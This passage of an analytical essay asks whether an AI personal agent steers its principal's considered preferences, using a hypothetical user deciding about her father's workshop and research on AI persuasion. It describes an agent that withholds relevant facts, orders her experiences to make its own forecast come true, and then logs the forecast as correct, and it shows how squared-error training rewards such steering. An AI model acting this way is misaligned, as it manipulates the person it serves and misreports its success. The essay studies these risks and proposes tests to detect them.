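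In one experiment, gamblers in a Las Vegas casino chose between two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each. The safer bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. The researchers later asked for the lowest price at which each gambler would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% set a higher price on the riskier one.

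Slovic thinks people reverse their preferences between bets because naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws more attention to the odds. In a later study, such reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like movie passes and restaurant dinners instead of money. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the original finding. They listed thirteen possible objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists, but the reversals persisted in their own experiment.

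The gap can be even larger when the question is about saving lives. When people chose between two road safety programs, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the programs equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would have picked that program. Mara might likewise give one answer if the agent asks which life she would choose and another if it asks how much money would make up for losing the workshop, and neither question is obviously the wrong one to ask.

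Economists eventually got rid of the reversals in experimental markets by using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But Mara will sell her father's workshop only once, so she can't learn from repeated sales. A better objection is that these experiments recorded fairly quick answers. Someone who noticed that her answers conflicted might think it over and settle on one of them, and the experiments don't show that she would remain undecided after careful thought.

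Slovic and two colleagues recommended that researchers who ask the public to value the environment should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". The philosopher Douglas MacLean applied a similar idea to medicine, where doctors may think that they supply the information and the patient supplies the preferences. He argued that if the way doctors explain the options helps to create those preferences, they should shape them consciously and without dominating the patient. He offered no simple rules for doing this.

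Slovic adds that a strong rationale for a decision may protect the patient from later regret. That helps the patient, but it also makes a lack of regret weaker evidence that the decision was right. Kanwal and Tran cite related research in which people valued an option more after choosing it, mostly when their earlier preferences were weak or uncertain.

### Which idealized self?

Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar view through a philosophical argument in *On the limits of idealized values*. He examines the theory that something is valuable for a person if, and because, they would value it after some process of idealization. If a robot had "maximize paperclips" written into its code, we could make it smarter and better informed without changing its goal. People have no goal specified in this way, and their desires, habits and principles conflict. An idealization process therefore has to produce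 a coherent set of values from them, and someone has to choose the process.

One option is to choose the idealization procedure without reference to the person's own attitudes, for example by giving everyone full information. But information alone doesn't tell people how to resolve conflicts between things they care about for their own sake. The order in which they learn things may also matter. In Carlsmith's example, meeting Suzy, who loves the Stoics, leads to you reading Seneca in Delaware. A fully informed self might also be too alien to trust. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to fill the world with patterns of light and can't explain why to his present self.

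Another option is to let the person's actual attitudes determine the process of reflection. Mara could say whether she trusts her feelings at the workbench or her calculations at the kitchen table. But she may be as torn about this as she is about the workshop. Carlsmith compares this to asking a group that disagrees about voting rules to settle the matter by using the best rule. This option also leaves no grounds for criticizing people's present opinions about how to reflect, even if they would rather stop inquiring early and keep their mistakes.

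The remaining option is to use the process that the person would choose if idealized. This is circular, and Carlsmith objects that self-ratification is too easy to achieve. Adding more checks doesn't remove the difficulty. If the standard is what ten copies of you would conclude after a thousand years, someone can ask why it shouldn't be a hundred copies.

In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano suggests idealizing ourselves in small steps, with the self at each step approving the next. He thinks this works for a while, since we can often identify a version of ourselves that we would trust more than our present selves, but that it eventually leads back to hard questions about which idealization is best. Carlsmith also allows that different idealization processes might converge, or at least agree on a lot. For example, none of his plausible idealized selves wants to spend his life eating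 bricks. An agent could likewise be confident that no reasonable idealized version of Mara would burn the workshop down for fun, but still not know whether she should keep it.

A computer simulation gives some idea of how far careful reflection might converge. *Reflective equilibrium* is a method of adjusting particular judgments and general principles to one another until they fit. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, simulated thinkers who applied it to seven sentences linked by randomly generated arguments. Each thinker tried to maximize

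Z = 0.55A + 0.35S + 0.10F.

A measures how well the principles account for the judgments, S measures how much the principles explain and how few assumptions they need to do so, and F measures how close the judgments stay to the thinker's initial ones. When two adjustments scored equally well, the program followed both.

Of 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, a state with the highest possible score in which principles and judgments matched exactly. Of these, 10,440 led to only one. In the other 23%, the same thinker, starting from the same judgments and following the same rules, could reach more than one.

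Reflection still narrowed the possibilities a great deal. With one set of arguments, 1,143 different starting points led to 22 endpoints. The 23% is not an estimate for real people, who have far more than seven things to consider. Freivogel expects larger problems to allow more ties and therefore more varied endpoints.

Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create themselves, by making choices without trying to match any hypothetical self. One friend worried that his own idealized self might turn out to be a villain like Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self: "Your counterfactual self does not bind you." He admits that he hasn't worked out how such a choice can be free of any outside standard without being arbitrary.

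### Mara with two sound endings

Suppose Mara plans to spend a month of weekends at the workbench and to visit the city abroad, and whichever she does first affects how she experiences the other. If she starts at the workbench, her wish to leave falls to 0.2. The visit then feels like a pleasant holiday and raises it only to 0.3. If she starts with the visit, her wish rises to 0.9. The weekends then feel like a farewell and lower it only to 0.8. She has the same information either way, and neither order is obviously better.

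Someone who believes in a single idealized self could reply that a fully rational Mara would correct for the order. This is right about facts, since the order in which she reads two roofing estimates shouldn't affect what she thinks the roof will cost. But a weekend at the workbench can make her care more about the place, as well as show her how much she already cares, and then there may be no earlier, correct amount of caring to return to.

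Suppose her agent predicts 0.8 and books the flight first. Unlike the agent in the original story, it tells her about the neighbor and everything else that matters. She ends at 0.8, as the agent predicted.

The complaint that the agent steered her away from her real wish now looks weaker, because she had no settled wish. A sound course of reflection does lead to 0.8. But this doesn't excuse the original agent, because its silence about the neighbor was not part of any sound course.

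The same reasoning also undermines the agent's forecast. It was no truer that Mara would want to leave on reflection than that she would want to stay, so when the agent logs its prediction as correct, it is only recording which trip it booked first. Its main reason for acting on the prediction was that her idealized self knows better than she does. That reason fails here because she has two idealized selves who disagree.

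On another reading, the open ending makes the agent's conduct worse. If reflection alone couldn't settle the matter, it was up to Mara to settle it, and the agent did so for her. Queloz (2025) argues that where values don't form a consistent system, people have to play a greater part in practical thinking and can rely less on AI to do it for them. Mara could discover a wrong figure for the roof from a later invoice, but if the agent picks one of two sound endings, nothing she learns later can show that it picked the wrong one. If she faces ten such decisions over the years, each with two sound endings, they can turn out in 1,024 ways, and an agent that arranges the order each time selects one of them.

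Something has to come first. If the agent hadn't booked the flight, a cheap fare or her brother's free weekends might have determined the order, and nobody would say that a cheap fare took her choice away. This is a good defense of an agent that doesn't know the order matters, but one that does know can tell her so and ask where she would like to start. The choice would then be hers, even though she still couldn't be sure which ending she would prefer.

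Training could discourage the agent from asking. If the two orders are equally likely, the best single forecast under a squared-error penalty is 0.55, which will always be off by 0.25, for a loss of 0.0625. An agent that chooses the order can predict 0.8 and reduce the loss to zero. In the earlier calculation, an agent that could revise its forecast without penalty had no reason to steer Mara, but here it does. Letting it give each ending a 50% chance would make the forecast more honest but wouldn't remove the incentive, because a correct forecast made with certainty normally scores better than a divided one.

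### The Anchoring Problem

Even an agent that tries to follow its principal's aspirations has to decide which of them to follow as she changes. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the *Anchoring Problem*. Lang imagines an AI adviser with two models of its user, one of the person as she is and one of her *aspirational self*, the person she wishes to be. The adviser tries to bring her closer to her aspirational self. But aspirations can be vague or contradictory, and they change over time.

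An adviser that "chases the horizon" adopts whatever values its user now says she aspires to, so it may treat every moment of weakness as a change of values. One that "drops anchor" keeps to the values she started with, and may hold her to values she has outgrown. In Lang's example, an adviser reminds a lapsed vegetarian of her ideals, and she answers that she doesn't recognize herself in them. The adviser may have misunderstood her, she may have changed, or she may be making excuses.

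Lang's solution is *co-reasoning*, in which adviser and user give each other reasons and the user still makes the decisions. The adviser asks for more justification when a change is abrupt, important and poorly explained. If the evidence is inconclusive, the adviser leaves its models unchanged.

This is a sensible way to handle sudden reversals, but it protects less against steering, which can be gradual and come with plenty of reasons. Mara could explain each step of her six-week move to 0.8, often in words she got from the agent. If in the seventh week she suddenly wanted to keep the workshop, she would find that change hard to explain, and the agent would demand the most justification for a change that might well be her own.

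Steering can also undermine both of the simpler strategies. In the earlier table, the agent that updated its forecast settled with Mara at 0.55, so it was following a target that it had moved. The agent that held to 0.8 did commit to a fixed point, but that point was its own forecast rather than anything she had chosen.

Lang calls a version of this danger the Interference Problem. A user may believe a false claim about herself because the adviser seems to know her better than she does, and her believing it may then make it true. Lang suggests that advisers should by default be cautious about influencing people, for instance by keeping to factual claims and stating them with as little bias as possible. Still, Lang considers the problem old, since friends and advertisers also influence people's values.

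Queloz objected to all personalized advisers on the grounds that such a system "seeks to predict what the agent must decide", where the "agent" is the human user. Lang replies that this applies only to advisers that dictate the answer. In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), Queloz turned to the unequal power of adviser and user, since the adviser can always tell its user that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that her present view is an outlier.

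Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, answers that strong evidence ought to be hard to resist. If thirty friends and relatives all told you the same thing, you should take it seriously. But their views of you are at least partly separate. If the 132 occasions were all conversations with the adviser, it may have influenced every one. Even a perfect record would show only what Mara has valued so far, which may not settle what she should do when both options fit her past.

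### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems help create people's preferences. They propose a system that tries to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, while meeting five constraints.

| Constraint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values don't conflict too much over time |
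| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, the person doesn't strongly prefer an alternative that was readily available |
| Bounded influence | The person's preferences stay close to a baseline, both at each step and in total |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape the person's preferences don't grow on average |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open |

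The endorsement constraint is

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's preference state at the end, D is their dissatisfaction with τ from that standpoint, and ε is the amount of dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. The judge is therefore the person that the interaction produced.

Steering can satisfy this constraint more easily than leaving the person alone can. Kanwal and Tran don't specify how to measure dissatisfaction, so suppose we use the distance between what Mara did and what she ends up wanting, where leaving is 1 and keeping the workshop is 0. If the agent steers her to 0.8 and she leaves, her dissatisfaction is 0.2. If she reaches 0.3 by herself and keeps the workshop, it is 0.3. With a tolerance of 0.25, the steered outcome passes and the unsteered one fails, because reflection without steering can leave a person somewhat divided. Kanwal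 and Tran mention that designers could instead judge endorsement over a period. That would help if the period began before the steering did, since Mara's objections from that time would then count.

Inner coherence can also favor steering. Their formula adds up all the conflict among a person's wants, goals, identity and values, whatever caused it. Mara's total is higher while she is torn, and an agent could lower it by persuading her that leaving suited her career, character and values.

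Bounded influence gives the most direct protection. In the six-week calculation with lasting influence, Mara was 0.25 above the baseline of 0.3 after one conversation, so a limit of 0.2 per step would have stopped the agent at the start. The same limit would also stop an agent that always books the flight first. If the baseline leaves the order to chance, Mara ends at 0.55 on average, and the agent raises that by 0.25 to 0.8.

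But the formula compares only averages. An agent could toss a coin and steer her firmly to 0.3 or 0.8 depending on the result. She would still end at 0.55 on average, so the agent would stay within the limit while making the choice for her every time.

Epistemic integrity wouldn't stop an agent that only arranged the order of Mara's experiences, since this needn't give her any false beliefs. Empowerment is more useful because it would discourage the agent from giving away the tools or promising the lathe to a buyer while it was unsure what she wanted. However, this requirement weakens as the agent becomes more certain, and Mara's agent was sure of its 0.8. If she can reach two sound endings, the agent should keep both available until she has chosen, however confident it is about which one she will reach.

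Kanwal and Tran present their constraints as a starting point and say others might choose different ones. They leave the baseline, the measures and the tolerances to later work, and give no formula for empowerment. How well their proposal would protect someone like Mara depends largely on those choices, especially on whether anyone other than the agent sets the baseline.

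## How far conversation with AI moves considered views

Defenders of the four views disagree about whether an agent can win its principal's approval without serving her. They also disagree about whether the conclusion she would have reached without steering is a usable standard, since nobody can observe it and there may be more than one. How much these disagreements matter in practice depends on how far an agent can steer a person.

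Researchers have measured how far AI systems move people's opinions, though no experiment can settle whether serving someone is different from winning their approval. The control groups in these experiments also give some idea of how usable the views people would reach without steering are as a standard.

How long a change in someone's view lasts matters as much as how large it is. In the formula for Mara's case, k is the strength of the agent's influence. With a k of 0.05, one conversation would move her only from 0.3 to 0.325. But if the influence never wore off, one such conversation a week would bring her to about 0.77 within a year.

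### Conversations compared with deliberative polls

To judge an AI's influence on opinion, researchers need some idea of how opinions change when people think harder. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls for this, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. The organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced reading material, have them discuss it in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other, and then survey them again. People who disagree about which way an AI should move public opinion might still agree that this is a legitimate way for opinions to change.

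The researchers used 65 policy proposals from four American polls conducted between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting rules, energy and how chatbots should behave. They recruited 4,088 people in the US, who each rated the proposals on one subject, talked with one of six AI models, and rated the proposals again. Three quarters of them discussed the proposals and were encouraged to treat the model as a discussion partner. The rest, a control group, talked with the model about travel. The six models each came from a different developer and included OpenAI's GPT-5 and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Nobody told the models to argue for a particular side.

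The discussions lasted ten minutes on average. About 44% of the people who had discussed the proposals said talking to the model had changed their views. Their ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, moved by an average of 0.94 points for the political proposals and 1.30 for those about chatbots, counting moves in either direction. Some of this movement would have happened anyway, because people seldom give the same rating twice.

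Proposals that had gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more in the AI conversations. This association was statistically significant for both the political proposals and the chatbot proposals, and the control group showed no sign of it. So the resemblance came from discussing the subject, not merely from using a chatbot or answering the same questions again.

Deliberation in the polls brought participants' opinions closer together, reducing the standard deviation of their ratings by 0.13. After the AI conversations, the standard deviation rose by 0.11 for the political proposals and 0.10 for the chatbot proposals. The rise was significant in itself, but the difference from the control group was not (p = 0.07), so discussing the proposals may not have caused it. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but hardly changed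 in the conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have been more likely than fellow citizens to tell people what they wanted to hear, though they didn't test this.

Hewitt and colleagues warn that a model and a discussion among citizens may produce similar shifts in people's views in quite different ways. They also acknowledge that experts have to choose the reading material for a poll, and that nobody can choose it neutrally. If a model gave people important information that the poll had left out, moving away from the poll's result could be an improvement. They therefore don't recommend training models to match the polls.

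The experiment offers some support for the idea of an unsteered standard. Its travel group provides an inaction baseline for a whole population, since it shows how people's ratings would have changed without the discussion. The polls resemble the good deliberation with other people that Mara might have had. But both give only averages, and an agent could match those while moving many individuals the wrong way, like the thousand agents that reversed every principal's decision and left the totals unchanged. There is also no such poll about Mara's workshop.

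Participants' opinions of the models would not have shown how the models influenced them. They rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most measures and found DeepSeek accurate, compelling and enjoyable, but the six models barely differed in how they changed people's views.

### The same questions from a journal and from an agent

Mara's decision is more like choosing a career than judging a tax policy. In a randomized trial by Serena Soh and colleagues, young adults in the US spent four days reflecting on their careers. They chose a goal, picked an obstacle and a way around it, planned three steps and imagined their future selves. Some did this by talking with an agent running on GPT-4o, while others answered nearly the same questions in an online journal. The trial ran first with 165 students and then with a national sample, in which 224 people finished.

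In the national sample, people who had talked with the agent ended up slightly less committed to their career plans, and slightly more doubtful, than people who had written in a journal. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) reports standardized effects of 0.04 to 0.08 for these differences, and 0.1 would usually count as small. The agent's users were also more flexible about their careers, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of options. This could be good for someone who had settled on a career too early, so the trial doesn't show that the agent served people worse than journaling did.

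Nepal and colleagues, who include several of the trial's own researchers, then audited all 17,930 turns of its conversations. Two people coded a sample by hand, and language models whose coding had agreed well with theirs coded the rest. In the national study, the agent had instructions not to be overly agreeable and to ask gently challenging questions. It praised participants in 52% of its turns and challenged them in 1.2%. More than half the participants never received a challenge. The agent praised them about as often when they described a setback as when they explored an option, and somewhat more often when they had just committed to something.

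The researchers could not link this praise to any outcome. Asking people to decide was the only behavior they could link to a worse outcome. The journal asked its users for each decision once and accepted whatever they wrote, but the agent almost always asked again when someone said they didn't know or wanted to combine two options. Just over half of these exchanges ended in a commitment, which people worded less firmly than their other commitments. In nearly half of all its requests for a decision, the agent also praised the participant or an option, so it was often not neutral about the choice.

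People who received more of these requests reported more doubt at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their doubt at the start (standardized association 0.25). But the agent asked again when people hesitated, so their initial hesitancy may explain both the extra requests and the later doubt. In an analysis of 107 people, this was also the only one of 32 associations to remain significant after correction for multiple tests. Among the students it was weaker and not significant.

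Only the comparison with the journal showed that participants ended slightly less settled than they might have been. Within a session, the certainty of their statements about their plans rose from 4.11 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, so if the agent had judged its work by its own transcripts, it would have concluded that it was helping people make up their minds.

This is evidence that guidance can change what people conclude after reflection, but not that an agent can make its own prediction come true. Unlike Mara's agent, which aimed for a specific conclusion, the career agent had no forecast of what anyone would choose. It pressed people to reach a decision but did not favor any particular career throughout.

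The trial also shows why it is hard to say what someone would have concluded without an agent. The journal is a sensible baseline, but it also guided people, because it gave them the same questions in the same order. Someone who thought about their career on long walks, or talked it over with an uncle, might have reached yet another conclusion.

### AI systems told to persuade

Larger experiments have studied AI systems that argue for a particular position. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 people in the UK on 707 political issues. On average, the conversations moved people 9.4 points toward the model's position on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people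 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start 26.5 points. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. Some of the most persuasive models also made more false claims, but the falsehoods don't seem to have been what changed people's minds, since telling one model to make up information made it no more persuasive. An agent like Mara's, which says only true things, may therefore lose little influence by doing so.

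*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with human persuaders in four experiments involving 18,978 conversations. The AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and had spent about eight hours researching the issues. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

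The difference came mostly from how much information the AI could supply. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Unlike her brother, Mara's agent isn't limited to human length and speed, and it also chooses much of what she reads.

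A personal agent may know a lot about its principal, but personalization has added little to AI persuasion so far. In the 2025 experiments, information about the person made the models only 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and no method of using it added more than a point. This is good evidence against the fear that an AI needs only a few personal details to find out where someone is easily swayed.

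These experiments are much weaker evidence about an agent that has read someone's messages for years. At most, the models had the person's initial opinion, their explanation of it, and nine facts such as their age and party. The arguments for a national policy are also much the same for everyone, while Mara's decision depends on details of her own life. An agent could dwell on the leaking roof and deliberately leave out the neighbor only if it knew about them.

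### How much of the change lasts

In the first of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. In the 2026 experiments, 2,782 people rated their opinions again five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In another of these experiments, the AI had persuaded people to give more to charity than professional fundraisers had, but Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect an effect on donations four and a half months later.

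This fading is reassuring about a single conversation, but a personal agent can return to the subject before the last conversation's effect has worn off. Suppose each talk moves Mara a fifth of the way from her current position to the forecast of 0.8. (Moving 9.4 points from the middle of a 100-point scale covers about a fifth of the distance to the end.) Suppose also that her shift away from 0.3 wears off at a steady rate, leaving 40% of it after a month without talks. If they keep talking, her wish to leave eventually settles into a regular cycle.

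| How often they talk | Mara's position just after each talk, once it has settled |
|---|---|
| Monthly | 0.45 |
| Weekly | 0.58 |
| Daily | 0.75 |

A single talk would take Mara to 0.40, so monthly talks add little, while daily talks bring her most of the way to the forecast. The calculation assumes that the fiftieth talk moves her as much as the first. Later talks may well move her less, because people tire of hearing the same case and an agent can run out of new facts. They could also move her more if she comes to trust the agent more. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the questions for future research. They also point out that their persuaders and participants were strangers, and that AI may have no advantage over someone a person already knows and trusts. Mara, however, already knows and trusts her agent.

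Some changes in moral judgment may fade more slowly than changes in opinions about policy. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then discussed some of the acts with them, with instructions to make their judgment more lenient if they had rated the act above 5 and stricter if they had rated it below 5. The average of the high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Among the 26 people who had also given low ratings, the average of those ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings did not change for acts that participants discussed with a neutral chatbot.

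The sample was small, and the chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule out this drift as the explanation. They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing, but this is only indirect evidence. Despite the paper's title, the experiment measured judgments of particular acts, and someone can become more lenient about one manager's favoritism without caring less about fairness.

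Still, the result is relevant to the test Carlsmith discusses, which treats persuasion as suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. The same chatbot made some judgments stricter and others more lenient, as instructed. A stronger experiment would have the chatbot push similar people in opposite directions about the same act.

### Influence without a recommendation

Mara's agent asked questions and offered considerations but never told her to leave. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested a similar AI "thinking partner" with 200 US adults. Participants wrote advice for strangers facing real dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their values after each dilemma. Before advising on the second dilemma, some participants talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had instructed the models to support people's reasoning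 without recommending a decision or promoting any values. Other participants read a fixed set of considerations written by AI.

Compared with the readers, people who had talked with a model gave more weight to personal interests, especially power and achievement, relative to their ties and duties to others. The differences ranged from 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and all three models moved people in nearly the same direction. Participants' opinions of the models didn't predict who shifted. The effect had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone considered without AI.

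A brief shift can still matter if someone makes a decision while it lasts. In Mara's case, a shift toward personal achievement would favor the job abroad over her father's workshop. She would find it hard to notice the shift, or to avoid it by changing suppliers, since the models had similar effects. But the experiment doesn't show that the shift changed anyone's decision, because the participants were advising strangers and Rahman and colleagues did not find that the participants' advice became more alike.

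Suggested wording can influence people even without a conversation. In experiments led by researchers at Cornell University, people answered questions about contested issues such as the death penalty, and some of them saw AI autocomplete suggestions biased toward one side. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that their attitudes moved toward the AI's position, even among people who used none of the suggested text. They tended not to notice the bias or the change in their own views, and warning them before or after the task didn't help. The two experiments had 2,582 participants in total, according to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*

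A personal agent could plausibly influence its principal this way, because it routinely drafts messages. If Mara's agent suggests "I'm excited about this opportunity" in her reply to the foreign employer, the sentence may affect how she feels about the job even if she deletes it. In the experiments, however, the researchers deliberately biased the suggestions. Nobody knows how strongly an agent's own forecast of its principal's wishes would affect the messages it drafts.

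Mara's agent can also influence how she sees herself. In *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (2026), Li, Song and colleagues had 92 people rate themselves on 20 traits before and after chatting with GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes. They also had GPT-4o rate itself on the same traits 100 times and averaged the ratings. Half the participants chatted about personal topics, such as what they would do if money were no object, and half about impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular on the internet.

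After the personal conversations, people's descriptions of themselves were about 8% closer to GPT-4o's ratings of itself. They also became more similar to one another. The change after impersonal conversations was smaller and not statistically significant. Longer conversations were associated with larger changes. Of the people who discussed personal topics, 72% said they hadn't noticed any change in how they saw themselves.

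The people whose self-descriptions moved most also enjoyed the conversation more, which fits the earlier evidence that people's approval is a poor measure of influence. But they may have just come away feeling better about themselves, rather than taking on the AI's personality. Most of the 20 traits were positive, so feeling better would also have moved them toward GPT-4o's self-description if that was flattering. Li and colleagues describe the changes as short-term. They also measured movement toward the AI's own traits, whereas Mara's agent moves her toward its picture of her. No experiment so far has given an AI a mistaken description of someone and then checked whether that person comes to fit it.

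### Long-term steering remains untested

No study has tested whether an AI agent that knows a person well can steer that person's deepest values over months or years. The best-controlled experiments mostly involve one conversation per issue, with an AI that knows little about the participant. The Newcomb experiment found changes in people's choices, not in their values.

Longer studies leave other parts of the question open. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of more than 30,000 turns of persuasive conversation, collected over four weeks. Each participant discussed one assigned topic throughout (climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation). Researchers can use data like these to test whether persuasion builds up from week to week, but Mara's agent took longer than four weeks to change her mind, and none of the topics was a decision about the participant's own life.

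*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a much longer period. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept using AI for companionship tended to have lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with other people. The users chose for themselves whether to have a companion, and the study measured their well-being, not whether their values had changed. Still, if a personal agent had a similar effect on Mara's social life, she would have fewer friends to talk to about the workshop, and so fewer people to offset the agent's influence.

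The AI systems in these experiments also couldn't act for participants, for example by arranging a call with a happy former colleague, finding a buyer for the lathe or booking a trial abroad. None of the systems first predicted what a participant would want on reflection and then helped that participant reflect. These omissions suggest that the measured effects could understate what a personal agent can do.

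These results could also overstate how far conversation moves considered views. Most people have thought little about the details of national policy, and a few good facts can change their views a lot. Mara has known the workshop all her life, and her feelings about it may not change in response to 294 words per reply. A k of about 0.2 is a reasonable estimate for one conversation about policy with an AI that is trying to persuade. Nobody has measured k for a decision like hers, with an agent she has trusted for years.

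## Tests that could make endorsement informative again

Mara's agent predicted that she would end at 0.8, and she did and was glad. An agent that steered her there would leave the same record as one with good foresight. To tell them apart, researchers have to create cases in which the two would leave different records.

Parts of the method already exist in other settings. Hospitals hide an AI system's predictions from doctors, experimenters withhold AI advice at random, and AI safety researchers have proposed scoring a system only on answers that nobody reads. Applying these methods to a personal agent is an extrapolation, and so is using opposite forecasts or a second adviser to check how informative an endorsement is. No published trial has tested a personal agent in any of these ways.

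### Sealing the prediction

The simplest precaution is for the agent to record its forecast before it first discusses the question, in a file that it can't change and Mara can't see. She opens the file only after writing down her own conclusion.

Hospitals run a similar test, called a silent trial, in which an AI system makes predictions about current patients but clinicians can't see the predictions. *The silent trial* describes a system for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. In earlier tests, when comparing an affected infant with an unaffected one, it scored the affected infant higher about 90% of the time. In the silent trial this fell to 50%, no better than chance. The developers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was blocked, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the figure rose to between 85% and 91%. An agent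 that predicts Mara's past decisions well from her old messages might do just as badly on her next one.

The method also works in routine care. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that a children's hospital stored predictions for 1,052 admissions over six months without showing them to clinicians. But according to the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, there is no formal guidance on how to run such trials, and hospitals' methods vary.

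A sealed forecast prevents the agent from revising its prediction once it sees where Mara is heading, and prevents Mara from reading the prediction first and then deciding that it fits. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), participants generally found made-up predictions about their own behavior convincing, whether the supposed source was an AI, astrology or a personality test. Fell suspects that a similar effect helped convince people that their energy agents represented them well. The test should therefore compare the agent's written forecast with Mara's own written answer, without asking her whether the forecast sounds like her.

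Sealing the forecast doesn't help, however, if the agent still guides Mara's reflection. The hidden hospital system only predicts, but Mara's agent also chooses her questions and arranges her calls, and it has access to the forecast while doing so. In the earlier calculation with lasting influence, she would still reach 0.79 after six weeks, close to the sealed forecast of 0.80.

This difficulty arises in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), which tests a system that learns people's values through conversation. A language model discussed examples of an AI agent's behavior with each of 30 participants, guessed which features they were judging by, and suggested others to consider. Participants then labeled 50 cases, and the model predicted their labels 9% to 12% more accurately than a version without the reflective dialogue. The dialogue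 may have revealed what people valued, or it may have led them to adopt the model's suggestions. The accuracy figures can't show which, because participants labeled the cases after the dialogue.

A sealed forecast alone would therefore not be enough under any of the four views about what endorsement is worth. It is useful only when combined with some control over the guidance.

### Withholding guidance at random

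Suppose an agent records a sealed forecast for each of 200 questions that its principals face. For each question, a coin toss then decides whether the agent guides the principal's reflection or stays out of it. The toss has to come after the forecast, or the agent could save its boldest predictions for the questions it will guide.

In this invented example, 85 of the 100 guided conclusions match the forecast, and 45 of the 100 unguided ones do. The gap is 40 percentage points. Its standard error is

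√(0.85 × 0.15 / 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.061,

so the 95% interval extends about 12 points either way, from 28 to 52. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a gap, and because a coin chose the groups, easy questions shouldn't have collected in one of them. The guidance must have moved people toward the forecasts.

The 45% is the better measure of the agent's foresight, but it has to be compared with how often guessing would match. If each question had five equally likely answers, guessing would match 20% of the time, so the agent would know something about its principals, but with only two answers guessing would match 50% of the time, about as often as the agent did.

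The gap between guided and unguided cases doesn't show whether the guidance made people's conclusions worse. A helper who predicts that Lonnie will want water, and then tells him he is dehydrated, will also produce a large gap. A third group could help, in which people discuss the question with human advisers who don't know the forecast. If 80% of this group's conclusions matched the forecast, most of the 40 points would probably come from help that any competent adviser could give. If only 50% did, most would come from something particular to the agent.

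The unguided group also needs a definition. *Althea* (2026), a study of AI help with checking claims, used two groups without AI, one that did no checking and one that searched for evidence on its own. *Althea* points out that asking someone to evaluate a claim already prompts some reflection, so no group is wholly without intervention. Asking Mara to write down a conclusion about the workshop would also prompt some reflection.

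The agent's silence can influence people too. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), researchers told one group that an AI would give recommendations when it judged them beneficial, though it abstained at random. Someone who believed the researchers might take silence as a sign that their first choice was fine, so Mara should know that her agent's silence is determined by a coin flip.

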